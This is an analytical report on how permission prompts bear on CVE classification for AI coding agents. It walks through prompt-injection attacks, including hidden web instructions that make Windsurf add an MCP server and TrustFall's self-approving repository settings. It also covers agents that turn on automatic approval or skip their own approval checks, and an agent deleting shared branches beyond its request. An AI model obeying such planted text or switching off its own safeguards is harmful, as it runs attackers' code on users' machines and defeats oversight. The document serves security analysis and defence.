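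Anthropic's other answer, in a statement to OX quoted by ITPro, was that the finding was not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". This only makes sense for coding tools, in which a person sees a prompt before the agent edits a settings file. Nobody sees a prompt when a stranger adds a server to a public copy of LangFlow. The statement should be taken seriously as a defence of Claude Code, but it would not work as a defence of the protocol, and Anthropic may never have meant it as one.

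Anthropic later updated its security policy to recommend caution with stdio connections.

Many other suppliers and maintainers also declined OX's reports. The OX Security advisory names Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor among the coding tools, and LangChain, FastMCP, Amazon and NVIDIA among those whose software passes the commands along. OX summarises their reasons without quoting the replies, which may have been more careful than the summaries.

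Some vendors replied that their product exists to let its user run code, which is a good answer only if the user owns the machine. Others said that they supply only the connection, and that developers who build on it must secure their own products. That is a normal position for a maker of libraries, provided the documentation makes the danger plain.

A few pointed out that the commands run in a sandbox. OX accepts that this keeps an attacker away from other users' data, but says the attacker could still use the supplier's computers to mine cryptocurrency or disguise his traffic. This would harm the supplier, although any service that rents out sandboxes for running code runs the same risk with every customer.

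The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* now explains that a malicious local server can already run code "by virtue of being run", and that the development kits do not protect either side of a stdio connection from the other. It treats reports that one side can merely crash or stall the other as out of scope. This is the Windows argument about administrators again. It is sound, but it doesn't fully answer OX's complaint that an outsider could choose which program to start.

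Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, agrees more with Anthropic than with OX. He told Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, that the flaw looks more like a failure by applications to check their input than a bug in the protocol. He still thinks the findings are grave, because if the protocol stays as it is, thousands of developers must each get the check right, and some won't for years.

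### Windsurf and the missing prompt

The coding tools are the best test of the permission view because the attack was nearly the same for all of them, while the suppliers' prompts differed. In each tool, as in the readme case, the agent can edit a settings file that starts programs.

Windsurf is a code editor built around an agent. In OX Security's demonstration, the victim visits the attacker's website and copies what looks like a useful prompt. When Windsurf then fetches the site, it receives text that differs from what the victim saw and contains a hidden instruction. The agent adds a server to the settings file without showing the victim the change, and the attacker's command runs immediately.

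OX calls this a "zero-click" attack. That slightly overstates it, since the victim has to copy a prompt and give it to the agent, but she never gets a chance to refuse the change.

NVD's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026), published on 15 April, attributes the vulnerability to prompt injection and describes the command as running "without further user interaction". INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a severity score of 8.0, which is high under CVSS, although OX labels the flaw critical. The record came from MITRE, not Windsurf's supplier. OX's research lead told Muncaster that Windsurf's security team never replied and that the flaw remained unpatched in early May.

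Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot all required at least one action from the user before the file changed. OX Security reports that, for that reason, their suppliers did not consider the finding a vulnerability, and none of the four products received a CVE ID for it. The hostile text, the file and the effect were much the same in all five products, so one prompt to the user apparently accounted for the different treatment.

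This pattern is limited evidence. Windsurf conceded nothing, and OX does not report taking any of the refusals to a Root, so no neutral party has ruled on the other four. The pattern does show how suppliers apply the permission view to their own products. It also shows that the view constrains them, because a supplier who holds it has no defence for a product that behaves like Windsurf.

OX Security objects that users could approve the edit without knowing what it contained or what it was for. The tools evidently varied, since OX credits Copilot with an explicit warning. A user who accepts a warning that a new entry will run a named program on her computer makes a much more informed decision than one who approves an edit to a settings file in the middle of a long task full of edits.

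The MCP project already had a standard for a similar situation, in which a link installs a local server in one click. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), proposed in July 2025 and now final, describes products that run the command silently as having critical vulnerabilities. It requires products to show the entire command with all its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the user's explicit approval. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* repeats these requirements and adds that stdio is "not inherently vulnerable".

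Delimarsky admits that some users will approve malicious commands anyway and lists this as a remaining risk, which seems right. If the product has shown the exact command and explained what pressing yes will do, the supplier has no missing check to add, and customers would learn little from a CVE record except that they should read more carefully.

The standard covers one-click installation, which is slightly different from an agent editing a settings file, but the danger to the user is the same. There seems to be no good reason to tell her less about the command when an agent proposes it than when she clicks a link herself. If anything, she needs to know more when an agent proposes it, because she at least chose to click the link.

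### One flaw or a dozen

OX presents its findings as a single flaw with one root cause but obtained twelve CVE IDs for them. The CVE Program's rules give two ways to count the findings.

Rule 4.2.13 requires a single ID for products that share vulnerable code. The affected products use common code to start local servers, either directly or through a component such as LangChain's. If that code is vulnerable, there should be one record that names the development kits.

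Under rule 4.2.14, on shared specifications, each insecure product gets its own ID if there is a secure way to use MCP. OX's own technical account suggests that there is. In its example of intended use, the developer writes a fixed command into the program, so the application can use stdio without letting outsiders choose the command. In its example of bad practice, the developer passes along whatever the user typed. The consent dialog that Delimarsky describes is another secure way to use MCP in products whose users must be able to add their own servers.

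Rule 4.2.14 is the better fit. Almost every programming language has a function that starts another program, and nobody assigns that function a CVE ID when a badly written website lets strangers choose what it starts. The flaw is the route from the stranger to the function, which each product's developers built themselves. A CNA that was still unsure would reach the same result, because both rules recommend separate IDs when in doubt.

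With a single record for the kits, every developer using them would have heard about the danger at once. But scanners would also have flagged every product that contains the kits, including those that only run predetermined commands, and would have had no patched version to recommend.

The kits should still be improved, even if the flaws are recorded separately. OX Security suggested that developers set the permitted commands in advance or switch on an option whose name makes clear that it is unsafe. A list of permitted command names would be a weak defence on its own, since OX got past the lists in Flowise and Upsonic. The option is the better idea. Most products that let users add their own servers would probably have to switch it on, but their developers could no longer say they hadn't known about the risk. SecurityWeek reports that OX also proposed sandboxing commands at the protocol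 level. This larger change would break some servers, since many exist to reach the user's files and programs.

The suppliers' view increases the number of CVE IDs. Anthropic insists that the protocol is sound and that developers must use it safely, which supports the reading under which every unsafe implementation needs its own CVE ID. Anthropic and Google are among those developers, because Claude Code and Gemini CLI are implementations. Whether either product needs an ID depends on what its prompt showed the user at the time. If the prompt showed her the command, she allowed a program to run and the supplier is right. If it showed her only the name of a file, she allowed an edit, and the supplier is claiming a permission that she never gave.

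## The view that broad permission does not excuse the outcome

Researchers who report these attacks mostly accept that the user gave some permission, but they dispute how much it covered. A homeowner who gives a plumber her keys has allowed him into the house. But if a burglar phones the plumber, pretends to be her and gets him to leave the back door open, nobody would say she let the burglar in.

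On this view, a user's permission covers only what the supplier told her about and what she could reasonably foresee. A developer who opens a stranger's project expects to read its code and perhaps to build it. She knows that building it runs the project's scripts, and she decides when to build. She has not agreed to run commands that the stranger put in a settings file or got her agent to put there.

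### What can be wrong with a yes

Researchers make three complaints about permission, often without separating them. One is that the permission was uninformed, because the question didn't explain what would happen if the user agreed. A supplier can fix that by explaining the consequences in the question.

Another complaint is that the permission was too general. The user may have understood the question, but her answer covered so many actions that she could not have had this one in mind. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a single high-level task can trigger many smaller actions across several services.

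Overly broad permission can cause trouble even without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a project. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on her own machine. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked. Narrower permissions would help in such cases.

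The remaining complaint is that the agent used the user's permission to do what an attacker wanted. The user may have understood what she was allowing and had good reason to allow it, and a clearer request for permission would not have prevented this.

### TrustFall

The security company Adversa AI argued in May 2026 that uninformed permission does not excuse the outcome. The company's *TrustFall* describes an attack that doesn't need to mislead a model. The attacker publishes a repository with two settings files. One defines an MCP server by giving the command that starts it, and the other approves the server in advance.

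A developer who downloads the repository and starts Claude Code in it sees a trust dialog with the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a notice that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". Yes is already selected, so she only has to press Enter. The harness then starts the attacker's program, before the model has done anything. The program runs outside any sandbox with all the rights of her account, so it can read her passwords for other services and the source code of her other projects, which the word "here" gives her little reason to expect.

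Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust dialog warned that a project's MCP settings could execute code. It also let developers trust the folder with its MCP servers disabled. Anthropic removed both the warning and the option. This is Adversa's best evidence, because Anthropic had already shipped a more informative dialog.

Adversa AI also compares the MCP settings with a setting that turns off approval prompts. If a project tries to turn them off, Claude Code shows a separate warning in red, with "No, exit" selected. The MCP settings get no such warning, though Adversa considers them more dangerous because they start a program without waiting for the model to propose anything.

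Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. It considers the trust dialog the security boundary for a project's settings, and accepting the dialog means consenting to all of them. In its view, an earlier flaw that received a CVE ID crossed that boundary by letting a server start before the dialog appeared, but a server that starts afterwards does not cross it. In response to the comparison, Anthropic said that the two settings affect different surfaces and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence on one of them.

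Adversa argues only that developers who cross Anthropic's boundary do not know what they are agreeing to, and does not dispute where Anthropic drew it. This claim is narrower than Adversa's headline about a security flaw suggests. The CVE rule on surprising defaults still gives it some support, because the wording of the dialog is good evidence of what a developer would expect.

After Anthropic replied, Adversa tested three other command-line agents, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All three started the project's servers once the user accepted the trust dialog, in which "yes" was preselected. Adversa concluded that this was a shared convention and that it made no sense to disclose it to one supplier at a time, so it reports no responses from the other three suppliers.

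Gemini CLI's dialog warned about the project's MCP servers and listed them by name. Cursor CLI's gave a warning without a list, and Copilot CLI's asked only about trusting the folder, as Claude Code's did. A claim of informed consent is therefore much stronger for Gemini CLI than for Claude Code or Copilot CLI. Even Gemini CLI's list can mislead users, since the attacker chooses the server's name and can make it sound like an ordinary programming tool.

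In automated workflows, no one sees a dialog. Adversa tested Anthropic's official GitHub workflow on a repository of its own, and the planted program ran and sent out the workflow's secrets. Whoever installs the workflow agrees to have an agent examine other people's proposed changes. Anthropic could call that permission for the workflow to run, but the installer could hardly have vouched for changes that nobody had written yet.

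### The confused deputy

On this view, an agent that lets an attacker use the user's permissions is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. In the textbook example, a compiler on a shared computer has permission to write to the system's billing records. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save its debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrites the records. The compiler had permission to write to the file, and the user had permission to run the compiler, but nobody had given the user permission to change the records.

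The usual fix is to make the program check whether the person behind a request could have carried it out without the program's help. Cross-site request forgery exploits the same confusion, with the browser as the deputy. An agent is harder to fix because its authority comes from the developer, but the idea for an edit may have come from her or from something the agent read, and the harness receives only the proposed edit.

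Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) of Cymulate, a company that sells simulated attacks, report a clear example in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*. Kiro, an agent-based code editor made by Amazon Web Services (AWS), inherited a feature from Visual Studio Code that can run a command whenever the user opens a folder. The command comes from a settings file in the project, and Kiro's agent could write to that file without asking, so a hostile file could exploit the feature almost exactly as in the readme case.

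The developer had to trust the folder before Kiro would run anything from it. Kalendarov and colleagues call this decision "a one-time gate" because an injection can arrive at any time afterwards. They also triggered the attack through a web search, so the attacker didn't need to write anything in the folder. This answers the objection that the repository's author could have put the command in the settings file directly. The developer had agreed to trust the project's files, but not a web page that the agent found later.

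AWS received the Kiro report on 2 February 2026. It apparently rejected the report at first, since the questions and answers in Cymulate's *Zero-Click RCE & Prompt Injection in AI Tools* still say that AWS closed it without addressing the root cause. After the researchers published and worked with its security team, AWS released *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) on 2 June. Kiro now requires the user's explicit approval before the agent changes files of this kind. Cymulate gives the severity score as 8.8.

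In its bulletin, AWS attributes the flaw to insufficient restrictions on Kiro's file-writing tool. It describes the attacker as a remote person who causes the edit through crafted instructions without logging in. AWS thus treats the edit as the attacker's act, even though the agent made it under the developer's account in a folder she had trusted. This is one supplier's judgement about its own product and doesn't bind the others, but it is the closest thing to a ruling on the readme case, and it favours the researchers.

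### Five products and five responses

Cymulate's researchers tested four other products, all on Windows. Windows can search the current folder for a program before it searches the system folders. If a harness runs git without specifying its full path, a file with a matching name in the project folder may run instead.

| Product | How the attacker's program ran | Supplier's response |
|---|---|---|
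| Kiro | The agent edited a settings file, and the editor ran the command when the folder next opened | Fixed the flaw and assigned a CVE ID |
| Cursor CLI | The agent wrote a program into the folder, and the harness later ran it in place of a standard tool | Closed the report after eight days |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | The harness ran a program from the folder in place of git at start-up | Paid a bounty, rated the flaw low and promised no fix |
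| Gemini CLI | The same, at start-up | Accepted the flaw as valid but had released no patch when the findings appeared |
| Codex app | The same, when the user opened the folder | Closed the report as not applicable |

In every case, the product ran something because of a file's name or location, without checking who had put the file there. But the user's permission matters differently in each. Copilot CLI ran the planted program before it showed a trust prompt, so GitHub must have based its low rating on something other than the user's answer, perhaps the attacker's need to get a suspicious file into the folder first.

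OpenAI answered that an attacker who can replace git on someone's machine already has access to it. But the attacker only had to include a file in a repository that someone would download. OpenAI's answer would be a good one if he had to replace the installed copy. Cursor said that findings requiring a malicious program lack an attack vector, meaning a way to get the program onto the machine. But in Kalendarov and colleagues' demonstration, Cursor's own agent wrote the program to disk after reading a hostile instruction.

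AWS has since taken a different position on planted programs too. In August, its *CVE-2026-18656 & CVE-2026-18657* (2026) covered a flaw that let Kiro on Windows run a program planted in a project folder. In April, AWS had also assigned an ID to a flaw that let a maliciously named colour theme run code, although *CVE-2026-5429* (2026) notes that the attack works only if the user trusts the workspace when asked. AWS evidently doesn't regard trusting a workspace as consent to everything that happens next, whereas Anthropic told Adversa that this consent covers the project's entire configuration.

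### How people answer approval prompts

The suppliers' case is stronger when the harness asks the user to approve a particular action, because the user can refuse. How much stronger depends on whether users read the prompts.

Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high rate proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they don't approve everything. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

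The same post describes a more informative experiment. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and one approval prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own machines and knew someone was evaluating them, so they may have cared less than usual about what the command would do. Anthropic also had a reason to show that people do badly, because it published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the figures weaken Anthropic's reply to OX Security, because that reply relied on the user's explicit permission for a file change.

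Independent studies have similar findings, though none measures quite the same thing. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

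Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code did little better than the rest (61% against 67%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents did worse than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample is not representative, but the results give little support to the idea that better-informed users will protect themselves.

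Inspecting diffs, which show exactly what an edit would change, was one of the few habits associated with more careful approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly criticises current products because most of their approval prompts show only a raw command on one line. That command may reveal very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them, and prompts that did not make the effect clear were a factor in 31.

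Clearer prompts do not fully solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved.

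The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved the seven unrequested actions 40.3% of the time. Twelve let the agent read private messages, and 30 let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes, because a traveller might welcome the call. The agent also acted on its own initiative, with no attacker trying to make an action look harmless and no real money at stake.

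Yan asked another 35 participants to set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, keeping the decision for themselves. But when the agent then asked them about the unrequested actions, they approved two-thirds.

Human oversight still has some value. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an agent that uses websites. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), research on such oversight finds that it helps people avoid manipulative websites but also narrows their attention and adds to their mental load. The same paper cites a finding that people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them. It adds that a person may be unable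 to judge an action from the prompt because the relevant information is elsewhere, such as in what the agent did ten minutes earlier.

A CVE record is supposed to warn people that a product can let an attacker do harm, and the warning is just as useful when the victim gave permission. A supplier could reply that someone who signs a contract without reading it is still bound by it. That may be a fair way to decide who pays for the damage, but it doesn't determine whether people should be warned.

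### A limit on the category

The suppliers' best reply is that if every permission a user regrets is a vulnerability, there is no limit to what counts as one. Any agent that deleted the wrong file would need a CVE ID, even if its user had told it to delete files and no attacker was involved. More permission prompts would not help much, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew. The researchers' own evidence about inattention strengthens the suppliers' reply.

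Adversa AI proposes that Claude Code ignore settings in project files that start MCP servers or approve tool calls in advance. Claude Code would accept such settings only from the user's own configuration, a company administrator or the command that starts it. Adversa also wants a separate question about MCP servers, with "no" as the default answer, and one approval for each new server. Teams that share MCP servers would have to opt in once.

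The Kiro fix similarly limits the agent's own edits. The agent can still change ordinary project files, but it must ask before changing a file that can make the editor run a command. In both cases, untrusted content should not be able to start programs or widen permissions unless the user knowingly allows it.

Under that test, most actions that a user later regrets are not security flaws. If a user tells an agent to delete a folder and later wants it back, no untrusted content gained anything. If she reads and approves the exact command that a new server will run, she has knowingly allowed it, even if she was unwise. It is a flaw if a repository can approve its own server, or if a readme can get a start-up command into a settings file.

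The limit also keeps the number of prompts down, because few files and settings have this kind of power. Anthropic already applies the idea in part. Claude Code ignores several other risky settings when they come from a project file, including the one that turns on auto mode, so Adversa is asking Anthropic to extend an existing rule. Developers may still click through the new prompts, but they are more likely to read a rare prompt that names a program than one of many requests in the same afternoon.

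Permission is similarly narrow in auto mode. Anthropic says that its classifier treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and that the default rules block changes to the agent's own permission settings. This is much closer to the researchers' view than to Anthropic's answer to Adversa, although a supplier can add a safeguard without admitting that its absence was a vulnerability.

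The classifier can also be wrong about whether the user consented to an action. In an early test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17% of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for the action.

The researchers' limit works well for coding agents, whose worst failures usually involve running a program. It works less well for the customer-service agent that a stranger persuades to reveal a confidential note. The agent changes no settings and starts no programs, but it is still a confused deputy because the stranger has used its permission to read the notes and send replies.

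## How different kinds of permission change the answer

Suppliers have ruled on cases across almost the whole range of permission, from users who had allowed nothing to users who had allowed a command by name. Ordering these cases by how much the user allowed tests both views fairly. If permission decides the classification, suppliers should stop classifying cases as vulnerabilities beyond some level of permission. If permission covers only what the user could foresee, they should keep doing so at every level, provided the product did something the user had no reason to expect.

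### Code that ran before the question

Claude Code shows a trust dialog when a developer starts it in a new folder. On some machines with Yarn, a JavaScript package installer, an attacker's project could run code before the developer answered. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), which reproduces Anthropic's advisory, explains that a project's Yarn settings could make Yarn run the project's code whenever something checked Yarn's version number. Claude Code evidently made this harmless-looking check before the developer accepted the dialog.

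Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.39, and GitHub assigned the CVE ID. According to MITRE's record, *Claude Code vulnerable to command execution prior to startup trust dialog* (2025), the attack works only if the machine has Yarn 3.0 or later and the user starts Claude Code in an untrusted folder.

A supplier could have used the second condition as a defence, since developers choose whether to start an agent among a stranger's files. Anthropic treated it only as a circumstance of the attack. That was right, because the dialog exists so that people can open a folder before deciding whether to trust it. Running the code before that decision broke an explicit policy. The CVE definition covers such violations, and both views lead to the same answer.

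### An approval step that the agent could skip

Strands Agents is an open-source kit from Amazon Web Services for building agents. One of its ready-made tools runs Python code on the agent's host machine and asks the operator for approval each time. Another tool, called batch, lets the model request several tool calls at once.

The Python tool also had an option that turned off the approval prompt. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026), a crafted prompt could make the agent pass this option through the batch tool, and the code then ran without approval. Since version 0.8.5, the Python tool reads the option only from a variable the operator sets on the machine, so nothing the model writes can supply it.

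AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* describes a similar flaw in the kit's tool for running operating system commands. The tool let the model set the option to skip approval as one of its inputs, so the model could in effect turn off its own approval prompt.

In these decisions, AWS treats the prompt as one that only the operator can waive. This rejects a strong version of the permission view, which might hold that an operator waives the prompt when his agent does, because the agent works on his behalf and with his rights. AWS also advises against giving the Python tool to any agent that processes untrusted content, but it did not use that advice as a reason to refuse an ID.

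### An agent that changed its own permissions

In the readme case, the developer has let the agent edit project files, and one of those files determines what the harness runs. Microsoft and Cursor each published a CVE record for this kind of flaw in August 2025.

Microsoft's record for GitHub Copilot gives little detail. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) names Visual Studio 2022 as the affected product and attributes CVE-2025-53773 to command injection, but doesn't mention settings or approval. It links to a post on Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace the Red. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes what Rehberger had reported, but it concerns Visual Studio Code, a separate product.

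In Rehberger's attack, hostile text led the agent to overwrite the project's settings file with a line that turned on automatic approval. The harness would then run, without the user's approval, whatever the model proposed.

The editor asked the user to keep or undo each change only after the harness had saved the file. GitHub's own researcher exploited this to change the command that starts an MCP server. The editor reloaded the settings immediately, and the program he had named opened before he could respond. Being able to undo a change after it has been saved helps the user clean up, but it can't count as permission.

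GitHub released its fixes in stages. Visual Studio Code stopped letting the agent edit files outside the project folder, but this would not have prevented Rehberger's edit because the settings file was inside that folder. When GitHub published its article, a confirmation step for edits to sensitive files was still available only in a preview version. Microsoft's record lists Visual Studio 17.14.12 as the fixed version.

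Cursor's agent needed approval to edit existing files whose names begin with a dot, which often hold settings. NIST's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025) explains that the agent could create new ones without asking. Developers whose projects had no MCP settings file were therefore more exposed, because an attacker could have the agent create one and get a command to run on their machines.

Cursor fixed this flaw in version 1.3.9. Its advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, describes the prompt injection as a separate vulnerability that an attacker could chain with this one. The CVE ID covers the missing approval, as Thacker would recommend.

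The repaired check was also flawed. MITRE (2025) lists another CVE ID, CVE-2025-59944, for the way Cursor compared the names of protected files. The comparison was case-sensitive, but many computers treat names that differ only in case as the same file. An attacker could presumably evade the check by changing the capitalisation of a protected file's name.

In both Copilot and Cursor, the developer had allowed the agent to edit project files. If the agent's edit counted as the developer's own, the suppliers could have relied on the exception for documented changes by an authorized user. Neither did, and Amazon took the same position on Kiro in 2026. The Copilot decision is stronger evidence, because Cursor already asked before editing existing settings files and its supplier may only have been fixing a faulty check.

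### An allowed command with a new meaning

The flaw in CVE-2026-22708 let an attacker change what a command on Cursor's allowlist would do.

A shell, the program that carries out typed commands, handles a few commands itself instead of starting another program. MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) explains that Cursor ran some of these built-in commands even when they weren't on the allowlist and the user hadn't approved them. These commands could change environment variables, the named values that programs look up when they start. Some of these values tell a program which other program to run.

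Docker, which sells isolated environments for running agents, describes Pillar Security's demonstration of the attack, which worked even with an empty allowlist. The harness showed the developer an ordinary git command, and when she approved it, the attacker's program ran. The prompt displayed the command accurately, but the step that had changed what it did never appeared on her screen.

Pillar reported the flaw in August 2025, and Cursor released a fix the following January. The harness now asks for approval if it can't classify a command.

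Cursor published this bypass as a vulnerability, although it should have been an easy case to refuse. The user had approved the command, either in advance or on the spot, and the documentation already had a disclaimer. In October 2025, three months before publishing the vulnerability and while Pillar's report was still open, Cursor told users that it did not consider the allowlist a security control and that bypasses might be possible.

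The disclaimer and the decision can both be right, because Cursor never said that listed commands were safe, but it did promise to ask before running unlisted ones. Cursor ran the built-in commands without asking, and no user had agreed to them. Overlooking a whole class of commands also seems specific enough for the exception in rule 4.1.6. Anthropic reached a similar result for errors in how Claude Code recognised read-only commands, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) records.

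In the Cursor case, the harness ran commands that it should have shown the developer. Docker concludes that nobody did anything wrong, which is true of the developer but not of the harness.

According to Docker's history of the technique, the security company Elttam described in 2020 how to use environment variables to run code. At the time, an attacker had to be on the victim's machine already, and anyone with that access had easier ways to do damage. When an agent reads a stranger's readme, the attacker no longer needs that access. The technique therefore gives the attacker something he did not have before, which is the criterion in the CVE rules.

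### A truthful question that left something out

In September 2025, Anthropic published an advisory about the wording of a Claude Code trust dialog, which asked "Do you trust the files in this folder?" According to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), the dialog didn't properly explain that answering yes would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without asking again. The dialog had worked as designed, and nothing in the advisory suggests that code ran before the user answered. Anthropic accepted that users might not have understood what they were allowing and reworded the warning in version 1.0.87.

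GitLab's copy of the advisory lists no CVE ID. The researcher who reported the wording, known as avivdon, also found that Claude Code could run a project's code before the user accepted the dialog. That second flaw did receive a CVE ID, and GitLab lists it as *CVE-2025-59536* (2025). Anthropic published the two advisories a month apart. Both concerned the same dialog, and the main difference was whether the code ran before or after the user accepted it.

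This is the closest comparison to a controlled one in the public record, but it is easy to overinterpret. Anthropic doesn't explain why the wording flaw has no CVE ID, and perhaps nobody requested one. The current CVE rule on surprising or poorly documented defaults would support assigning an ID.

The update reworded the warning. The same answer still lets the same files run, but users have a better idea of what they are agreeing to. By publishing an advisory, Anthropic accepted that a user's incomplete understanding could be a security problem even if the code did what its developers intended.

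Adversa AI made much the same argument about TrustFall, which Anthropic declined. The TrustFall dialog did mention executing files, but not MCP servers. Anthropic's decisions may be consistent if a general mention of execution is enough, but Anthropic has not said how specific a warning has to be.

### Approvals that the user switched off

Cursor's Run Everything mode runs every tool call automatically. A copy of Cursor's documentation at Tech Dev Notes (2026) recommends the mode for users who accept the risk and want no approval prompts. Cursor has also warned people never to use it, because it skips all safety checks.

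If a user turns this mode on and a hostile readme then causes a command to run, the product has behaved as documented. The CVE rule on documented changes by an authorized user fits this case almost exactly. The researchers' own limit gives the same result, because the user knowingly allowed it. There does not seem to be a published decision on such a report, and a supplier that rejected one would have no advisory to write.

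Permission to act without approval prompts still has limits. If the operator has set an allowlist, the agent must still follow it, as Google accepted when it fixed Gemini CLI, which had ignored the allowlist when prompts were turned off.

Documentation can also widen what a user has permitted. Visual Studio Code can now ask users to approve edits to sensitive files, but its documentation includes a warning that automatic approval modes can bypass this step. A user who read the warning and then turned on such a mode would have little basis for complaint if the agent changed her settings. Without the warning, she could fairly say that she had agreed to quick edits to her code but had not agreed to let the agent change the settings that limit it.

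### The decisions compared

The last column of this table gives the rule that best fits each case. Suppliers rarely explain which rule they applied, and most of these decisions predate the August 2026 edition.

| Case | What the user was asked or had allowed | What happened | Supplier's decision | Fix | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-65099 | Nothing yet, because she had not accepted the trust dialog | The project's Yarn settings ran code | Vulnerability, with a CVE ID | Patch in version 1.0.39 | Violation of an explicit policy |
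| Strands Agents Tools, CVE-2026-78379 | Nothing for this code, because the prompt never appeared | The agent passed an option that skipped approval | Vulnerability, with a CVE ID | Only the operator can set the option | Violation of an explicit policy |
| GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Edits to project files, with review only after saving | The agent turned on automatic approval | Vulnerability, with a CVE ID | Patch in Visual Studio; confirmation for sensitive edits in Visual Studio Code | Violation of an implicit policy, since an authorized user did not make the change |
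| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | Edits to project files, except existing settings files | The agent created a settings file that led to a command running | Vulnerability, with a CVE ID | Patch in version 1.3.9 | Surprising default |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-22708 | Commands on an allowlist, or a single command shown in a prompt | Unseen commands changed what the allowed command did | Vulnerability, with a CVE ID | Approval for commands that the harness can't classify | Specific flaw in an imperfect defence |
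| Claude Code, GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | Trust in the folder, after an incomplete warning | The harness could execute files without asking again | Advisory, with no CVE ID listed | New wording in version 1.0.87 | Poorly documented default |
| Cursor, Run Everything | Every tool call, after a clear warning | The agent acts without prompts, as documented | No known decision | None | Documented change by an authorized user |

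Someone who believes that permission settles the matter can accept most of these results, because in all five cases with a CVE ID the harness did something nobody had approved. They would disagree about the incomplete dialog, where the user said yes and the harness did what her answer allowed, but Anthropic still thought the wording needed an advisory.

The table can't show how often permission leads a supplier to refuse a report. Five of the seven cases have CVE IDs largely because public databases contain the reports that suppliers accepted. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* lists flaws that Anthropic acknowledged, including a parsing error that let a command run without the usual approval prompt. Reports that Anthropic declined, such as TrustFall, don't appear in this kind of list.

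Suppose a supplier receives ten reports of skipped prompts and accepts nine. It also receives 50 reports in which the user had approved something, and accepts two. The database would then hold nine skipped prompts and two disputes about permission. A reader might conclude that permission is rarely an issue, although it was the issue in 50 of the 60 reports and the supplier rejected 48 of those 50.

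Counting the known refusals doesn't solve this problem. Most are public because a security company chose to publish them, and such companies prefer striking findings about famous products. Published records are, however, good evidence that a particular kind of permission did not prevent a flaw from receiving a CVE ID in at least one case.

### What separates the cases

How much permission a user gave predicts these decisions poorly. Cursor's user had approved a specific command, while Claude Code's user had answered a general question about a folder. Yet the Cursor flaw received a CVE ID, and Anthropic's advisory on the folder question lists none. Four other questions explain the decisions better.

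An attack that bypasses a check the supplier promised normally counts as a security flaw, whatever else the user has permitted, because she gave those other permissions on the understanding that the check would work. The promise can be in the manual or implied by a prompt that always appears before a certain kind of action. A general disclaimer doesn't cancel the promise. Cursor now describes its run modes as best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary, but it would have had no reason to publish CVE-2026-22708 if that description settled the matter.

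This test gives suppliers an awkward incentive to promise less, so that they have fewer promises to break. Cursor, for example, supports a trust dialog for folders but leaves it off by default. A developer who opens a hostile folder in Cursor may therefore not be asked whether to trust it, so an attacker has no dialog to bypass.

If the trust dialog was off by default and the developer never chose to do without it, Cursor can't cite her permission, only its own documentation. The CVE rules let a CNA excuse a default that is consistently well documented and widely known, but most Cursor users probably don't know about this one.

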